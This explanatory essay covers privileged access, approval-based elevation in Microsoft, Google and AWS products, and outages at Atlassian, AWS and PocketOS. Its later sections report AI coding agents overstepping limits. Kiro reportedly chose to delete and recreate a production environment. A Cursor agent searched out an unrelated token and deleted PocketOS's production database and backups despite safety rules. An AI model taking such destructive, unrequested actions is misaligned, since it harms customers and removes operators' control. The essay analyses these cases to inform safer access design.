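If people can't change production, the pipeline, the chain of programs that tests and releases changes, needs the permissions that engineers used to hold. Barrett and colleagues give the example of automation that logs in to web servers with the same broad access as an administrator. A bug in that automation could take down every web server at once, which an engineer typing commands on one machine at a time would struggle to do.

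Data from GitHub suggest that companies give pipelines too much access. Developers there can set up workflows that test, build or release their software automatically, and GitHub gives each workflow a temporary token for the repository, the store of code it works on. In *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022) examined 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories and reported that 99.8% were over-privileged, because they could change the repository as well as read it. As in other cases, the time limit on these tokens does not narrow what they allow.

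The 99.8% mainly measures how many developers kept GitHub's default. At the time, workflows could write to the repository unless their developers restricted them, and only 900 of the 447,238 contained the setting that controls this. Of those 900, 62% were read-only. The researchers argued that most such automation does not need to change code, but the 99.8% does not depend on what each workflow needed. Their sample may even contain an unusually large share of workflows that did need write access, because they found repositories through events generated by GitHub's automation account, including changes to the repositories.

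The same study found that GitLab's built-in pipelines, unlike GitHub's workflows, could not write to the code by default. In February 2023, GitHub (2023) called its default too permissive and made new tokens read-only, but only for new organisations and repositories. Four months later, GitHub (2023) said that a significant number of workflows still had write access they didn't need, and released a tool that monitors a workflow run and recommends the minimum permissions.

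Huang and Lin, in *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, followed 18,938 workflows in popular, active repositories. The share with no permissions setting fell from 84.7% in December 2022 to 74.9% in September 2024. All of these repositories were created before 2023, so GitHub's new default did not automatically apply to them, and many of the workflows without a setting probably still have write access. But repository owners can change the default themselves, so not all of the 74.9% are necessarily over-privileged. Parkinson and colleagues were still citing the 99.8% figure in October 2026, more than three years after GitHub changed the default.

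If a company automatically applies whatever appears in a repository, a workflow with write access to the repository can also change production, unless something else requires a review. Barrett and colleagues propose having a separate system sign each configuration file, so that the program delivering the file cannot substitute another.

Czapiński and Wolafka concede that automation makes mistakes, but argue that these are easier to fix because a company has to correct a program only once, whereas new people keep joining teams and each can repeat an old error. This is a good argument about repeated mistakes, but a later fix gives less protection against the first one, which a program can carry out hundreds of times before anyone notices.

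### The Atlassian outage of April 2022

Atlassian sells software that teams use to plan and document their work, including Jira and Confluence. Each customer's site holds all of its Atlassian products and data. In 2022 Atlassian needed to remove an old app, Insight, from customers' sites because the app's functions had become part of another product. Atlassian (2022) reports in its post-incident review that engineers used an existing script and an established process for the removal.

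The team that requested the removal was supposed to supply the apps' IDs but supplied the IDs of entire sites instead. The deletion function accepted both kinds of ID and deleted the matching app or site without a warning. On 5 April, the script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes.

Atlassian had taken several of the precautions Google recommends. The script went through peer review, a test in staging (a copy of the system for trying out changes) and a small first run in production.

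| Check | What it covered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Which deletion function the script called, and how | Whether the IDs belonged to apps or to whole sites |
| Test in staging | Whether the script worked there | The wrong IDs, which did not exist in staging |
| First production run, on 30 sites | Whether the script removed the app without side effects | The wrong IDs, because this run used a correct list from before the mix-up |

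These checks gave good evidence that the script worked, but the mistake was in the list engineers fed into it. The first production run could not serve as a canary for the second because the second used a different kind of ID. To catch the mistake, reviewers would have had to examine the script and the list together, and a column of ID numbers is hard to check by eye. Software could have looked up each ID and stopped if any belonged to a site.

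A narrower permission could also have stopped the script. The script needed to delete one app, but a single function deleted both apps and sites, so permission to call that function covered both. If Atlassian had split the function in two, as Barrett and colleagues' advice implies, it could have let the script delete apps but not sites.

Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm, because the script deleted the sites through a standard workflow. The first customer complained at 07:46 UTC, eight minutes after the deletions began and 15 minutes before they ended. If the script worked at a steady pace, about two-thirds of the sites still existed then. Atlassian began its major incident process at 08:17, 16 minutes after the script finished. A rollout that paused after the first few sites to check that they still worked would probably have saved nearly all the sites.

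The deletions also removed contact details for the customers' administrators. Most affected customers couldn't use the normal support form, which required the address of a working site. Atlassian had backups, but it had prepared to restore only one or a few sites at a time. Its first method took about 70 steps and 48 hours for each batch. Engineers then found a way to reuse the sites' old IDs, which removed more than half the steps and cut the time to about 12 hours. The last customers got their sites back on 18 April, up to 14 days after losing them. Most customers lost no more than five minutes of data.

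TechRadar's *Atlassian reveals more on huge outage* (2022) quotes an earlier company statement that described a second error. The script could either mark data for deletion, so that staff could still recover it, or delete it permanently. Someone ran it in the wrong mode as well as with the wrong IDs. Atlassian kept permanent deletion for legal and similar requirements, so a routine clean-up did not need that permission either.

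Atlassian immediately blocked bulk deletion of sites. It also promised to try future deletions on its own sites first, extend them to customers in stages, and test in advance that it could restore what it deleted. By November, Atlassian (2022) had limited the ability to delete data to the services that needed it. It was also preparing a 14-day delay before any site deletion became final. Customers would be unable to use the site during the delay, so a mistaken deletion would still interrupt their work, but an administrator could ask for the site to be restored.

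## Time-limited elevation with approval on the major cloud platforms

A company that can't build tools like Google's can keep its existing roles and use a product from its cloud provider to make people request them. Microsoft is a useful example because it sells such a product and has published the rules its own engineers follow.

Microsoft's cloud customers use Privileged Identity Management (PIM) for time-limited elevation. PIM is part of Entra, which controls who can sign in to Microsoft's cloud services and what they can do there. Microsoft's engineers use a separate internal system called Lockbox.

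### One request, from eligibility to review

Suppose the online shop keeps its orders database on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and the database freezes again. The on-call engineer can use Privileged Identity Management (PIM) to get the database administrator role only if an administrator has already made her eligible for it. Eligibility gives her none of the role's permissions, but it lets her activate the role for a limited time. The company can leave her eligible indefinitely or set an end date.

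She selects the role in PIM and chooses how long she needs it, up to a maximum that the company sets between 1 and 24 hours. Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management* describes this limit and the other activation settings that the company controls. The company can also require her to prove her identity again, for example by confirming the sign-in on her phone. If she activates another role within the next 10 minutes, she does not have to do this again.

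The company can also require a written justification and a support ticket number. Microsoft Entra Privileged Identity Management (PIM) stores the ticket number but does not check it against any ticketing system, so it accepts a mistyped number or the number of a closed ticket.

Approval is optional in Microsoft Entra Privileged Identity Management (PIM). Without it, PIM activates the role as soon as the user meets the other requirements. If a company requires approval for an Azure role, it must name at least one approver, and Microsoft recommends two. Approvers don't need to hold any role, so a company can choose a team lead who has no access to a database to approve requests for it, but it can also choose someone who knows too little about databases to judge those requests.

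Naming two approvers in PIM provides cover when one is unavailable. The first to respond decides, and PIM cannot require both to agree, according to Microsoft's *Lab 26*, a training exercise for administrators. The rules differ slightly for roles that govern Entra itself. If a company requires approval for one of these roles but names no approvers, the holders of the most powerful administrator roles become the approvers by default.

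Once an approver accepts, PIM attaches the role to the engineer's existing account instead of giving her a new password. Her programs gain the extra permissions when they next obtain an access token. The Microsoft white paper *Enforcing Zero Standing Access* (Kumar and Shin, 2018) contrasts this with older privileged access products, which lend administrators a shared, powerful account. When people elevate their own accounts, the logs include their names, so a company investigating an incident doesn't have to compare several logs to work out who did what, as it would with shared accounts.

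PIM's history records the request and the activation but not what the engineer types afterwards, so the company has to rely on Azure and database logs or add a tool that records sessions. When her time runs out, PIM removes the role from her account but leaves her eligible to activate it again.

A reviewer can then compare her justification with the logs. A less frequent review checks whether she still needs to be eligible. Microsoft said in its *September 2024 progress report* (2024) on the Secure Future Initiative, its company-wide security programme, that it had begun reviewing people's access to its engineering systems every 180 days.

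### What a justification does when a person writes it

Writing a justification makes the engineer stop and think about what she is going to do and to which system, even if nobody reads it. This benefit probably fades with repetition, and someone who activates the same role every morning is likely to paste in the same sentence.

The justification also gives the approver something to check. The approver can compare "orders database frozen, restart needed" with the alerts, the on-call rota and the ticket, but cannot check a reason as vague as "maintenance". Even a specific and truthful reason shows only that the engineer needs access. She may still type the wrong command, as happened in the Amazon S3 outage.

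Finally, the stated reason leaves a record that a reviewer can compare with the logs. If an engineer asked for access to restart one database and the logs show changes to three, the reviewer can ask her why. There may be a good explanation, such as a fault that was wider than it first looked, but without the stated reason the reviewer might not notice anything unusual.

A company can keep some of these benefits without an approver. Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026), which draws on the security-testing company's work for clients, recommends requiring a justification but no approval for roles that staff use every day, such as service desk roles, on the grounds that approving each routine activation adds little security and wears approvers out. The company still has a record, but nobody checks the justification before access begins.

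Software can also check part of a justification. Dani explains in *The importance of hardening customer support tools against cyberattacks* that Microsoft's customer support staff have no standing access to support tools or data, and receive access only for active cases. A support worker with no open case therefore can't get access, however convincing their written justification is. PIM's ticket number field doesn't offer this protection, because nothing verifies the number. An open case shows only that there is work to do, so somebody still has to judge how much access the work requires.

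All three benefits depend partly on the requester being a person, who finds writing a reason mildly tedious and may have to defend it to a colleague later. An AI agent can write a fluent justification for every request with almost no effort.

### How Microsoft's own engineers get access

By default, Microsoft's engineers have no standing access to customers' content and no privileged access to production, according to Microsoft's *Identity and access management overview*. To become eligible for elevation, an engineer has to pass background screening, complete training and get a manager's approval. Microsoft then creates a separate account for the engineer's work on the service, and that account has no administrator privileges of its own. Engineers repeat the training every year and the screening every two years, and those who fail or miss either automatically lose their eligibility.

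An engineer who needs more access makes a request in Lockbox. Microsoft lists six conditions for Microsoft 365, its office software and email service:

- The engineer is eligible for a service account.
- They belong to the Lockbox role that matches the work.
- The time they request is within the permitted maximum.
- They have a legitimate business justification.
- The resource is within the scope of their work.
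- A manager approves.

Software can check most of these. Lockbox automatically rejects a request that falls outside the engineer's role or exceeds a limit, so the manager never sees it. This sensibly lets the manager focus on whether the engineer needs the access now, which is hard to check automatically.

Lockbox also limits what the engineer can do after approval. Engineers work from locked-down laptops, and the commands available to them depend on the request the manager approved. For example, an engineer working on the email service might be able to run Get-Mailbox, which displays a mailbox's settings, but not Set-Mailbox, which changes them. With that access, selecting the wrong mailbox by mistake could not damage it. These restricted commands are close to the small, single-purpose functions that Barrett and colleagues recommend.

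Microsoft's published descriptions of these internal rules date from 2024. They explain how the system is designed, so customers have to rely on outside auditors for assurance that engineers follow it.

### Customer Lockbox and the customer's approval

Customer Lockbox adds the customer as a final approver when a Microsoft engineer needs to see the customer's content. In Microsoft's example, an employee cannot fix a fault in their mailbox, so their organisation opens a support request. A support engineer concludes that the repair requires access to the organisation's data. The engineer then submits an access request with the organisation's name, the support request number, the service involved, a start time and an estimate of how long the work will take.

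A Microsoft manager first approves the engineer's request. The customer's approvers then receive an email and sign in to accept or refuse it. If one accepts, the engineer can use commands that Microsoft approved in advance, and loses access automatically when the time is up.

This extra approval is optional, and for Microsoft 365 it is available only with the more expensive subscriptions or as an add-on. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) points out in its guidance for government bodies that a Microsoft engineer needs only Microsoft's internal approval to reach an organisation's content if the organisation has not turned on Customer Lockbox.

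The time limits vary between Microsoft's services. Microsoft publishes the limits for Azure and Microsoft 365 separately, and it has different rules for Power Platform, its tools for building business applications.

| Service | How long the customer has to answer | How long the engineer's access lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 12 hours | As long as the engineer requests, up to 4 hours |
| Azure | 4 days | As long as the request specifies |
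| Power Platform | Until a deadline given in the request | 8 hours, which nobody can change |

If nobody answers in time, the request expires and the engineer gets no access. A Microsoft 365 request that arrives at 7 p.m. expires by 7 a.m. the next day, possibly before anyone at the customer has seen it. Power Platform access lasts a fixed eight hours, which is longer than some repairs need, and the customer must accept all eight hours or refuse.

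The Microsoft manager knows the engineer's work, while the customer knows whether anyone reported a fault and how sensitive the data are. On Azure, the customer's approver can open the original support ticket from the request and read the history of the problem. On Microsoft 365, the approver has to contact Microsoft Support and quote the number to learn more. This takes longer, so busy approvers probably do it less.

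The customer also has a reason to approve the request, because Microsoft warns that the fault may persist if they refuse. Approvers are often waiting for the repair, which makes them poor judges of whether the engineer has asked for too much access.

The Microsoft 365 audit log shows customers each action the engineer took after approval, but it lists the user as "Microsoft Operator", so they can't tell which engineer it was.

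In an emergency, such as a major outage, Microsoft's engineers can bypass Customer Lockbox and act on Azure without the customer's approval. Microsoft says these break-glass events are rare and that most don't require access to customer data. Customer Lockbox also doesn't require approval when an engineer comes across customer data by accident, for example while capturing network traffic to trace a fault.

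On Azure, an approver must already hold the right role when Customer Lockbox starts to process a request. Someone who is only eligible for that role in PIM and activates it after receiving the request email cannot approve that request. Customers who use PIM to avoid standing privileges must therefore keep at least one approver's role permanently active or predict when requests will arrive.

A narrow role solves most of this, because people whose standing privilege only lets them answer Lockbox requests can do little damage with it. Azure already had such a role for requests about particular resources, but approvers of requests about the customer's whole Entra directory had to be Global Administrators, who can change almost anything in it. Topedia's *New admin role in Microsoft Entra* (2026) reported in June that Microsoft had added a role with a single Lockbox permission, so these approvers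 should no longer need to be Global Administrators.

### Where Google Cloud and AWS differ

Google Cloud's Privileged Access Manager follows much the same steps as PIM, but administrators set its rules in entitlements. Each entitlement specifies who may request which roles, on which resources, for how long, and whether they need a justification or an approver. A company can write two entitlements for one role, so on-call engineers could get it immediately at night while everyone else waits for approval. In PIM, the same settings apply to everyone eligible for a role on a given resource, so the company would have to create a second role to do this.

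Google's product can also require approval at two successive levels, which PIM cannot. A second approver helps if they know something the first does not, as with the manager and the customer in Customer Lockbox. If both see the same short request, the second may approve it just because the first did.

In 2023, AWS published Temporary Elevated Access Management (TEAM), an open-source application that customers install and run themselves, alongside the AWS service that manages their staff's sign-ins. A requester chooses an account, a role, a start time and a duration, and gives a reason. TEAM displays the logged activity from the elevated session next to the request, so a reviewer can compare what the engineer did with what they said they would do. PIM users have to combine that information from separate logs.

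Engineers using TEAM can keep their access after the approved time runs out. At that point, TEAM blocks new sessions with the role, but a session that is already open continues until it reaches its own limit, which the company sets separately at between 1 and 12 hours. An engineer with two hours of approved access and a one-hour session limit could start a session just before the two hours end and keep working for almost another hour. With a 12-hour limit, the engineer could have access for nearly 14 hours in total. Companies that use TEAM therefore need to keep both approvals and sessions short.

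### Access that stays too broad or lasts too long

PIM controls when a role is active but not what it contains, so the shop's engineer would still get the whole administrator role to restart one database. Kumar and Shin complained in 2018 that broad roles in older products similarly led to privileges "in terms of all or nothing".

The shop could make her eligible for the role on the orders database alone, which would at least protect the others. But this takes a lot of work in PIM, because settings belong to one role on one resource, and resources further down do not inherit them. If a company requires approval for a role across a whole Azure subscription (a large group of resources), that rule does not apply to the same role on a single database within it. A company with 3 roles and 50 databases would have to maintain 150 groups of settings instead of 3. It could automate this, but a small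 team may find it easier to leave the roles broad.

Compass Security also often finds maximum activation times of more than four hours for powerful roles, although such roles are usually needed only for short tasks. People can choose a shorter time but tend to accept the one PIM offers. In the earlier example of a company with 30 one-hour tasks a week, eight-hour activations would produce 240 privileged hours instead of 30. Other companies have paid for PIM but don't use it, or protect the best-known administrator role but leave equally powerful ones permanently assigned. Compass Security doesn't say how many of its clients make each mistake.

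Compass Security recommends limiting each activation of the most powerful roles to 2 to 4 hours and requiring approval. For everyday roles, it suggests 10 to 12 hours without approval. The longer limit keeps the role inactive overnight but does very little to prevent accidents, because someone who activates the role when they arrive at work will hold it all day.

PIM checks the engineer when she activates a role but does not tie the role to the window or device she used. Microsoft notes that she could activate it on an approved laptop and then use it from another device. For accidents, a script she started earlier for a different purpose is more worrying. If it runs under her account, it can gain the administrator role when it next renews its token, and a command that would have failed before she activated the role will then succeed.

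The end of an activation may not take effect everywhere at once. Access tokens for Azure DevOps, where Microsoft's customers store and build software, have traditionally remained valid for up to an hour (Wong, 2025, *Real-Time Security with Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) comes to Azure DevOps*). In 2025 Microsoft began to introduce continuous access evaluation there, which enforces a company's sign-in rules, such as a requirement to use a particular kind of device, in near real time. It doesn't necessarily cut off someone whose elevated role has just expired.

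Automatic approval is a more debatable weakness. Kumar and Shin advised companies to start with policies that approve every request automatically, then study the requests to decide which tasks need a person's approval. This lets a company learn what its staff do before it makes anyone wait, but a busy company may never get to the second step.

Automatic approval can still prevent accidents like AWS's in 2012, in which the developer would have had no reason to request access. But with no reviewer, nobody else can catch a request for the wrong role or database before it is granted. Automatic approval works best for narrow roles and short activations, where a mistake can do little harm.

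### Few published figures

Microsoft has published many figures on the access it has removed from software, but hardly any on people's access. In its summary of progress up to November 2025, Microsoft said its programme to reduce applications' high privileges was 78% complete. The more than 1,000 cases of high-privilege access reported in Cyber Security News' *Microsoft Eliminated High-Privilege Access to Enhance Microsoft 365 Security* also concern applications. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), published in July, reports that the company has shut down 1.4 million unused applications but gives no number for staff with permanent access.

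Three Microsoft reports describe how the company restricted people's administrator access, but they don't show whether it removed standing privileges from a few dozen people or several thousand. In September 2024, Microsoft reported removing permanent administrator access from two groups who ran its own Azure DevOps systems. The April 2025 report said that the company had "significantly reduced" the membership of administrator roles in its engineering systems, a phrase that Practical 365's *Practical Protection* quotes. The November 2025 summary adds that administrators of those systems now have to use just-in-time elevation.

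The reports show that permanent access can survive in a company that has a policy against it. Kumar and Shin wrote in 2018 that Microsoft ran its organisation and data centres on the principle of zero standing access for administrators. Six years later, Microsoft still had permanent access to remove from those two groups. It had also built a system to detect permanent access to production automatically and, where possible, remove it. A check of this kind is useful for any company with such a policy, and could have found the access that AWS had wrongly made persistent before December 2012.

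Measurements of approvals are even harder to find. Microsoft publishes how long a customer has to answer a Lockbox request, but not how long customers usually take, how many requests they refuse or how many expire unanswered. Its PIM documentation explains how to set up approval but gives no data on how approvers behave. Slow approvals matter because, as Microsoft acknowledged in its September 2024 report, developers and operators tend to work around security requirements that slow them down. If approvers take an hour to answer, engineers may activate roles before they need them or ask for the longest time available.

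A refusal rate would be hard to interpret even if companies published one. If approvers accept 99% of requests, they may be approving without reading, or engineers may rarely ask for access they don't need. Inside Microsoft, Lockbox rejects many of the worst requests before a manager sees them, so even a careful manager should refuse very few. A company could learn more by recording how often approvers open the linked ticket before answering, and how often a later reviewer decides that the engineer could have done the job with less access.

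## The December 2025 AWS interruption: an agent working with an engineer's role

Products such as Microsoft's PIM elevate a person's account, and any program running under that account, including an AI agent, gains the role too. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS, stopped working in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. An engineer had been using Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, under a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon and the Financial Times agree on these facts but disagree about whether the agent contributed to the interruption.

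### What the Financial Times reported and how Amazon replied

The Financial Times published its story on 19 February 2026. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, databases and settings that a service runs on. The interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

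Employees described a second incident involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding tools. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied the next day that the cause was a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, with or without AI, or through manual action. It said that no customer had contacted it about the interruption, and that the claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", so the problem was access control and "not an AI autonomy issue".

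Amazon and the newspaper's anonymous sources both have reasons to favor their own version of events. Amazon sells Kiro, and some of the sources may have resented being pushed to use it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership had set a target of 80% weekly use and was tracking adoption. Amazon wrote an internal postmortem, but its public reply is only 252 words long, so outsiders can't check either account against the records.

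A similar dispute followed in March 2026 over outages on Amazon's retail site. Amazon said that only one of them involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice from an outdated internal wiki, and that AI-written code had caused none. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting about the outages.

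### How an agent inherits a person's permissions

Coding agents such as Kiro often run on the developer's own computer. To act on AWS, the agent uses the developer's credentials on that computer, so it inherits all of the developer's permissions. The agent doesn't need a separate grant of access, so nobody has to decide what it should be allowed to do.

Inheritance is also convenient, because companies that have spent years writing roles for their staff have little wish to start again. AWS wrote in March 2026 that its customers wanted to use their existing permissions for agents rather than build a separate set of rules for AI.

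But those roles were never meant to be the only protection. In security guidance from April 2026 that covers Kiro, AWS warned that developers often let agents use their administrator credentials, or even production roles. Such roles are broad because the company relies on the developer's judgment to recognise a production resource and work out what would happen if she deleted it. An agent using her role has the same permissions without that judgment, and can make thousands of calls in seconds.

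Inherited permission also makes an accident harder to investigate, because the logs may record the engineer's role whether she or the agent gave the command. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) describes a remedy for agents on laptops. Agents such as Claude Code and Codex label the programs they start with the current session's ID. The company's sign-in system can add that information to the engineer's token, and AWS can then record it in its logs. This relies on agents not hiding their presence, which Steele considers a fair assumption. The logs would then identify the agent session that deleted an environment, but someone would still have to restore the environment.

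### Permissions a person would never choose to use

Suppose the online shop's engineer has a role that lets her delete the whole environment behind the shop's ordering system. In the five years she has held the role, she has never deleted anything important. Her record shows that the permission is harmless when she holds it, but not that it is harmless in general.

If the ordering system developed a fault, the engineer would look for the faulty setting and leave everything else running, because she knows that customers are placing orders. An agent asked to fix the same fault might choose to rebuild the environment from scratch. Rebuilding is often sensible in development, as it was for GitHub's test database, because the environment holds nothing of value. In production, customers would have no service until the rebuild finished, and any data without a backup would be lost.

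The agent could do this even if it understood its task, since a rebuild might well repair the fault. Nobody has published why Kiro made the choice that the Financial Times reported. Kiro's documentation page *Security considerations*, updated in June 2026, warns of similar surprises. A request to "optimize" a customer's rented servers might shut down running ones, and a request to clean up old files might delete important configuration files.

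Amazon is right that the faulty role would have let any tool or person delete the environment. But how the deletion happened, and who could stop it, would depend on who or what was using the role.

| What uses the role | How it could delete a production environment | Who could stop it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer typing commands | She picks the wrong target or misjudges the repair | The engineer herself |
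| A script | Someone wrote a deletion into it or gave it the wrong input | A reviewer who reads the script and its input |
| An agent | It chooses deletion as a way to do a task that never mentioned deleting | Whoever confirms its commands, if anyone does |

According to AWS's April guidance, a reviewer can read a conventional program and list every call it will make to AWS, but an agent's code shows only which tools the agent has, not which ones it will use or what it will use them on.

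Software without AI can cause worse outages than this one. AWS blamed a bug in its automation for a 15-hour outage in October 2025 that disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and other services. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

Even if agents make no more mistakes per task than people, they may make more in total because they may do far more work. As an invented example, suppose an engineer and an agent each make one destructive mistake per 100,000 tasks. An engineer who does 30 tasks a week would make one about every 64 years, while an agent that does 3,000 would make one about every eight months. A company could therefore reasonably leave a broad role alone for decades, then have to fix it within a year of letting agents use it.

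### How far the two accounts conflict

Most of what the two sides say is compatible. If the Financial Times's account is right, the interruption required both the overly broad role and Kiro's choice to delete. AWS's access controls would have refused the deletion if the role had been narrower, and the broad role would have done no harm that day if Kiro had chosen a smaller repair.

Amazon's evidence is therefore not enough to support its claim that the cause was "not AI". The misconfigured role made a deletion possible, but it doesn't explain why one happened. To rule out the agent as a cause, Amazon would have to show that Kiro did not choose the deletion, or that the engineer would have done the same by hand. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment.

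The newspaper's reporting also supports part of Amazon's case. People at AWS decided to give the tools their operators' permissions and to let the engineers work without a second approval. The senior employee who called the outages foreseeable was criticizing how people had set up the access as much as the agent itself.

Neither account states whether the engineer approved the deletion or had configured Kiro to act without asking. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action by default. According to Kiro's documentation, users can switch off these prompts with a single command, though it advises against doing so in production. If the engineer approved the deletion, "user error" would fairly describe the approval as well as the role. If the prompts were off, as the employee's remark about not intervening suggests, nobody knew about the deletion in advance. The documentation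 also holds users responsible for everything Kiro does, but that doesn't explain what happened.

The disagreement over the second incident is about which part of Amazon had it. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes Amazon as telling the newspaper that "in both instances, this was user error, not AI error", so the company had acknowledged two events before it called the claim about the second one false. An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

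They also describe the length differently. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not give its own figure or directly dispute the 13 hours. The lack of customer inquiries is weak evidence that it was short, because many customers could go a day without checking their spending.

### Peer review and narrower roles

Amazon's main remedy was mandatory peer review for production access, along with staff training. A company that finds a fault in its access controls would naturally add a check on access, as AWS did after the 2012 deletion, and peer review makes sense whether or not the user was to blame. For that reason, The Decoder makes a weak objection when it argues that introducing these measures only after the interruption is hard to reconcile with blaming the user.

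How much peer review helps depends on what the peer sees. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers production access for an agent. As in the S3 outage, a colleague would have no reason to refuse a truthful request for access. An engineer working by hand can usually tell the colleague roughly what she is about to do, but an agent would choose how to make the repair only after getting access, so there may be no plan to review.

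A peer could review the agent's commands instead, as approvers do with Google's Tool Proxy. But the peer would have to read them carefully, and Kiro already prompts the user to do that. People often skip such checks. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing. The survey covered code, not commands in production, and came from SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool.

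Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production, with or without AI. This is close to Google's policy, and it would mean that an agent working with an engineer's role inherits much less access.

For companies that do let agents work on live systems, AWS's April guidance recommends separate roles for agents, with fewer permissions than the equivalent roles for people. It advises companies to assume that an agent could use any permission it holds, and to decide in advance how much damage they would accept. The security team can also attach a permission boundary, which caps what a role can allow, even if someone later misconfigures the role. A suitable cap could have contained the fault Amazon described, whether the deletion came from Kiro, a script or the engineer.

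AWS also lets a person and an agent share a role under different rules. Agents can reach AWS through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. When AWS runs the server, it marks every call that passes through. A company can then write a rule that lets the engineer delete stored files but blocks deletion calls that carry the mark.

That rule has a large gap, which AWS acknowledges. Coding agents can usually also run shell commands. Those commands go straight to AWS without the mark, so the rule doesn't apply and the deletion succeeds with the engineer's permissions. To close the gap, a company has to either take away the agent's shell, which makes the agent less useful, or remove the delete permission from the underlying role.

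Giving the agent its own identity does not solve the problem if that identity has all of the engineer's permissions. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) quotes AWS's description of the agent identities it announced on 1 December 2026, each with "no more access than the person it's working for". By the Financial Times's account, Kiro already met that standard when it deleted the environment.

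## The PocketOS deletion of April 2026: a token that could do more than its purpose

At AWS, an engineer let Kiro work under a role that the company expected its tools to share. Four months later, another coding agent deleted a production database. Nobody had given the agent the credential it used, which it had found in a file.

The database belonged to PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. PocketOS ran its systems on Railway, a hosting company.

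### From a staging task to a deleted database

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described it the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company was using Cursor, a code editor whose built-in agent was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. Crane does not say which credentials were involved. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files. It needed a Railway token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent one delete command to Railway's API. Within nine seconds, the production volume and the backups Railway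 kept with it were gone.

Crane contacted Railway within 10 minutes. On Saturday morning, PocketOS's customers had no record of the people arriving to collect rental cars. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so he spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By 27 April it had recovered the data, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

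When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the volume was shared between environments. If so, it made two mistakes, choosing a destructive repair and then running it on the wrong target. But this is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model's explanation after the event is not a record of its reasons. The command is firmer evidence, because Crane and Railway both published it. It identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, much like the site IDs in the Atlassian outage, and nothing in it indicated that the volume was used in production.

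### What a properly scoped token would have allowed

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses people use to reach PocketOS's services. Railway did not limit the token to that purpose, so it authorized every action available to his Railway account, including deleting volumes. Crane says Railway did not warn him of this when he created the token.

A Railway account can contain several workspaces. Each workspace holds projects, and each project can have separate environments, such as staging and production. Railway's *Public API* documentation describes tokens that cover a whole account, one workspace, or one environment in a project. It mentions no limit on what an environment token can do inside its environment, so the table below assumes there is none. The last column describes a token that Railway did not offer.

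| Command | Account token, as the agent found | Staging token | Production token | Token for production domains only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a domain to the live service | Allowed | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| Delete the staging volume | Allowed | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Delete the production volume | Allowed | Refused | Allowed | Refused |

A staging token would have protected the database, but it could not have managed the live service's domains, which is presumably what Crane needed. A production token could have managed them, but it could also have deleted the database. Only a token limited by operation as well as by environment would have allowed the domain work without putting the database at risk. An agent could still have used that token to remove the live service's domain, leaving customers unable to reach the site, but someone could have restored the domain without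 losing any data.

The token was also long-lived, which made it a standing privilege. Companies change their domains only occasionally, so it didn't need to stay valid between changes. If it had expired an hour after Crane created it, it would probably have been useless to the agent that Friday.

Other providers offer narrower tokens. In January, Cloudflare (2026) introduced a permission that lets a token terminate users' sessions without giving it broader access to change an organisation's settings. DigitalOcean's *api:read* page, last edited in August 2025, describes a read-only scope.

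### Crane's account of responsibility, and Railway's

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and PocketOS had added its own safety rules to the project. The rule the agent later quoted forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. It did not mention databases, though an engineer would surely have understood that it applied to them too. Crane concluded that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the token system and the API must enforce the limits. This is the strongest part of his argument, because a token without the delete permission would have stopped the agent however it interpreted its instructions.

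He complained that Railway's API deleted a production volume without requiring confirmation, that Railway stored backups in the volume they were meant to protect, and that nobody could limit a token by operation, environment or resource.

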